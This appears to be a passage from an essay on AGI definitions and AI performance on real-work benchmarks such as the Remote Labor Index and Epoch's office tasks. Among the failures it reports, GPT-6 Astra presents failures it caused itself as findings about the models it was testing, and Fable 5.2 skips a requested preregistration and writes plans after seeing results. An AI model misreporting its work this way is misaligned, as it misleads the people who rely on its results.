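The best model in October 2025 had a rate of 2.5%. The later figures come from Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and from a ranking of 10 November 2026 that the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reproduced:

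| Date | Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best model tested | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 17.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

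Better models explain only part of this rise, because by July the testers had also improved the harness. Each model could work for up to 24 hours with more than 30 professional applications, and a second copy of the model acted as a demanding client and sent the work back for changes. Outsiders can't check most of the projects, because the testers keep 230 of them private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI says on its *Remote Labor Index* page that there isn't enough information to rate the benchmark's quality.

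A low automation rate isn't in itself evidence against general intelligence. An architect who drew one of the floor plans probably couldn't have animated an advertisement, and nobody could do all 23 kinds of work professionally. Mazeika and colleagues compare models with a whole market of specialists, which is a much higher standard than the abilities of one well-educated adult.

When a model fails a project despite seeming to have the separate abilities, the result is evidence on whether those abilities are enough for general intelligence. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen. Welingelichte Kringen reports that the hardest projects are still those in which many files have to agree, such as a 3D house that must look right from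 every side. The gap between tests and projects was widest in 2025. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's newsletter points out that GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the freelance projects, while Hendrycks and colleagues gave it 57% on their list of abilities.

But the projects don't clearly show that models fail because they have trouble combining abilities. If that were the cause, we might expect models to fail more often on longer projects, which usually have more parts to fit together. The Center for AI Safety found that models didn't succeed less often on projects that took professionals longer, though they do on the mostly software tasks that METR uses for its time horizons. Models failed at some jobs that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished others in minutes that would take a person hours. That pattern fits trouble combining abilities no better than it fits missing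 skills, especially in seeing, hearing and using graphical software, which are not on Gottfredson's list.

Forgetting between sessions can't explain most of the failures, because a model attempts each project in one run and the brief contains what the professional needed to know. The models of 2025 and 2026 therefore lacked more than one of the abilities this work requires, unless the professionals' years of practice count as the learning that the models lack.

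### Office work and the judgement it needs

In a smaller test, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements that an employee would have to meet. Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

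The mistakes are more informative than the score. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Astra could design an experiment, run it and describe the results, but it didn't check whether its own mistake had caused the failures. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's charts but still produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read.

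The 65% also leaves out a simple chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues removed because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that work. Dropping tasks once models can do them makes models look further from replacing people than they are. Newer models haven't closed the gap, however. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two in the title, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.

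Ethan Mollick saw similar lapses when he gave Fable 5.2 whole projects. He writes in One Useful Thing that the model chose a question in entrepreneurship research, found public data and wrote a paper that he thought was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper ran to 182 pages, because Fable answered every criticism from other copies of the model with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked it to preregister the study, which means publishing the hypothesis and methods in advance, but it didn't, and it wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results.

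The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He credits the model with solving extremely hard problems but says it has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. He calls the missing quality wisdom. This is one user's impression, but it fits what happened at Epoch.

Gottfredson's list has no separate entry for knowing when a result is suspicious, when a paper is long enough or what a client would dislike. The closest abilities in DeepMind's framework are metacognition and social cognition. Someone who maintains that meeting every item on the list is enough for general intelligence can count this knowledge as part of reasoning or comprehension, but must then accept that the usual tests of those abilities don't measure it.

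Models score even lower on longer assignments. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports on GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. In one task, the model must find the facts of an imaginary company takeover in about 2,000 files. The best model completed 12% of the assignments, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Safety filters lowered some models' scores in biology, computer security and alignment, so the results may understate those models' abilities in these fields.

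In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests. They concluded that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over whole professions. In a job, someone also has to find out what the client needs and adjust the work when the client changes their mind.

### Why a short test works for people

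An employer may give applicants word and number puzzles for a job that involves no puzzles. The test is useful because people's scores on different mental tests correlate. These correlations are much of the evidence for the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is meant to measure, but they may not hold for language models.

Several researchers have looked for such correlations by treating each model like one person in a sample. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), by Ryan Burnell and three colleagues, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, labelled reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. It found positive correlations between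 all the tests and a strong general factor, much as psychologists find in people.

However, a general factor among models may have a different cause. Larger models trained on more text tend to be better at everything. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more weights scored higher on the general factor, though the benefit shrank as models grew. A correlation between law and poetry scores across models doesn't show that any model uses one ability for both, just as countries with more hospitals tend to have more cinemas because rich countries can afford both. Ilić and Gignac left open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what the models have already learned.

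Training for a particular test can break the correlation. Suppose that, among ordinary models, scores on a law exam follow this rule, with scores and general ability both in standard deviations above the average model:

exam score = 0.8 × general ability + a part specific to the exam

If a model scores 2, the best estimate of its general ability is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which is far above average. But if the developer trained it on thousands of similar exam questions and this added 1.5 to its score, only the remaining 0.5 is evidence of general ability, and the estimate drops to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Contamination has the same effect without anyone intending it. An outsider who sees only the score can't tell which case applies. People prepare for exams too, but they can't practise on every published past paper.

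Developers' choices can create a factor. In 2025 Greg Burnham at Epoch AI analysed newer models' benchmark scores. After general capability, the largest pattern he found separated models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at mathematics and vision from models with the opposite strengths. He named the pattern "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models were so typical of the first group. In people, by contrast, psychologists would not expect one school's curriculum to produce a basic dimension of the mind.

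Some evidence suggests that models with higher general scores also do better practical work. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied behind them. The two pairs ranked in the same order on the Remote Labor Index in November. This comparison covers only four models, and the gaps between them were small.

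The scores are much less informative about the level a model has reached. An employer can usually infer from a candidate's excellent results on many difficult exams that the candidate could learn to make an acceptable chart. But the two models with the highest general scores failed Epoch's employee standard. Factor studies detect only differences between models, so they can't explain this failure if it comes from an ability every model lacks. Lasting learning through changes to the weights is one such ability, so no factor study of current models could show whether it matters.

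Some researchers also doubt that the inference holds for humans. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that IQ tests capture the values and conditions of a particular culture. Today's schoolchildren learn calculus and programming, which were out of reach for people a few hundred years ago, but that doesn't make the children more intelligent. Gopnik goes further, saying that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that different problems require different abilities and that no single kind of intelligence can do everything.

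If Gopnik is right that there is no such thing as general intelligence, no list of abilities can be sufficient for it. Her argument works against the idea of one all-purpose power, but it is weaker against most definitions of AGI, which use "general" to mean breadth. A person can have a broad range of abilities even if those abilities have separate causes and sometimes conflict. Gopnik could accept all of this and still say, as she does, that AGI is mostly a marketing slogan.

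### Declarations that AGI has arrived

In their 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue from breadth. The leading models of that year could deal with many topics, tasks, languages and kinds of input, and could take on new tasks from instructions or examples in the prompt. They compare these models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though it was slow and unreliable by later standards. If AGI means breadth at a modest level, their conclusion that these models are AGI is reasonable. If it also requires human-level performance in each ability, GPT-4's score of 35% on simple block problems, which most people solved, is enough to refute it.

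The 2026 Nature comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks had stronger models to draw on. It argues that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field or a mind that works like a human one, since no individual person is perfect or knows everything. Cases like Molaison's and Keller's support this argument. The comment also argues that we should judge models by what they do, as we judge other people. But when we judge people this way, we rely on knowing that human abilities usually occur together. Someone who explains a proof well can almost certainly also notice that an experiment returned no data. We need separate evidence to make that inference about models, and the tests at Epoch count against it.

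Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, demands both breadth and reliability. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet on five tests for 2029:

- explain what is happening in a film
- answer questions about a novel
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of working code from a description in ordinary language
- turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

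Musk would win if AI passed at least three of the five tests, so no single test is necessary. Each test also requires several abilities at once. Marcus's list therefore avoids two of the problems with Gottfredson's, although three out of five is as arbitrary as any other threshold. The cooking test requires a body, which most recent definitions don't require. Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American that common definitions dropped physical tasks after robots kept struggling to handle objects.

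Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 to replace the single threshold with levels. "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and the higher levels are "competent", "expert", "virtuoso" and "superhuman". They placed ChatGPT at the "emerging" level. Under this scheme, people who disagree about what counts as AGI can still agree on a model's level, but the proposal didn't specify which tasks to use or how many of them a general system must handle.

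According to Bauschard, Greg Brockman said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that it was not unreasonable to think that the AGI era had begun. He suggested that people might one day look back on Astra as its start, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Brockman set no threshold for AGI. He was predicting how historians will see 2026, and he could turn out to be right even if Astra lacks several abilities on the list, just as the smartphone era began with phones that lacked most of today's features. He also called AGI more of a mission or a spiritual concept, which makes it harder to say what evidence would prove him wrong.

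### OpenAI's economic definition

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition mentions no mental abilities. An advantage is that a failure in the workplace counts directly against a system, whatever caused it.

Meeting the charter's economic definition, however, is neither necessary nor sufficient for having the abilities that Gottfredson described. An ordinary adult is generally intelligent but doesn't outperform other people at most kinds of work. Thousands of narrow programs, each better than people at one job, might together satisfy the charter's wording, although none of them could learn another program's job.

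It is also unclear how to count "most" work, since one could count jobs, hours or wages, and include or leave out nursing, building and cooking. Cost matters too, because an employer may prefer a slightly worse worker that costs far less. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional tasks at about 5% of the cost per task. OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum setting. The test gave partial credit, so a high score could include work that a client would reject.

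The Remote Labor Index comes closer to the charter's wording because it gives no credit for unfinished work. Its best result in November 2026 was 41.3%, less than half. The index also counts work that only equals the professional's, whereas the charter requires a system to outperform people. Welingelichte Kringen adds that the index leaves out manual work, conversations with clients and projects that last for months, so its score does not measure the share of all remote work, or of all work, that a system can do.
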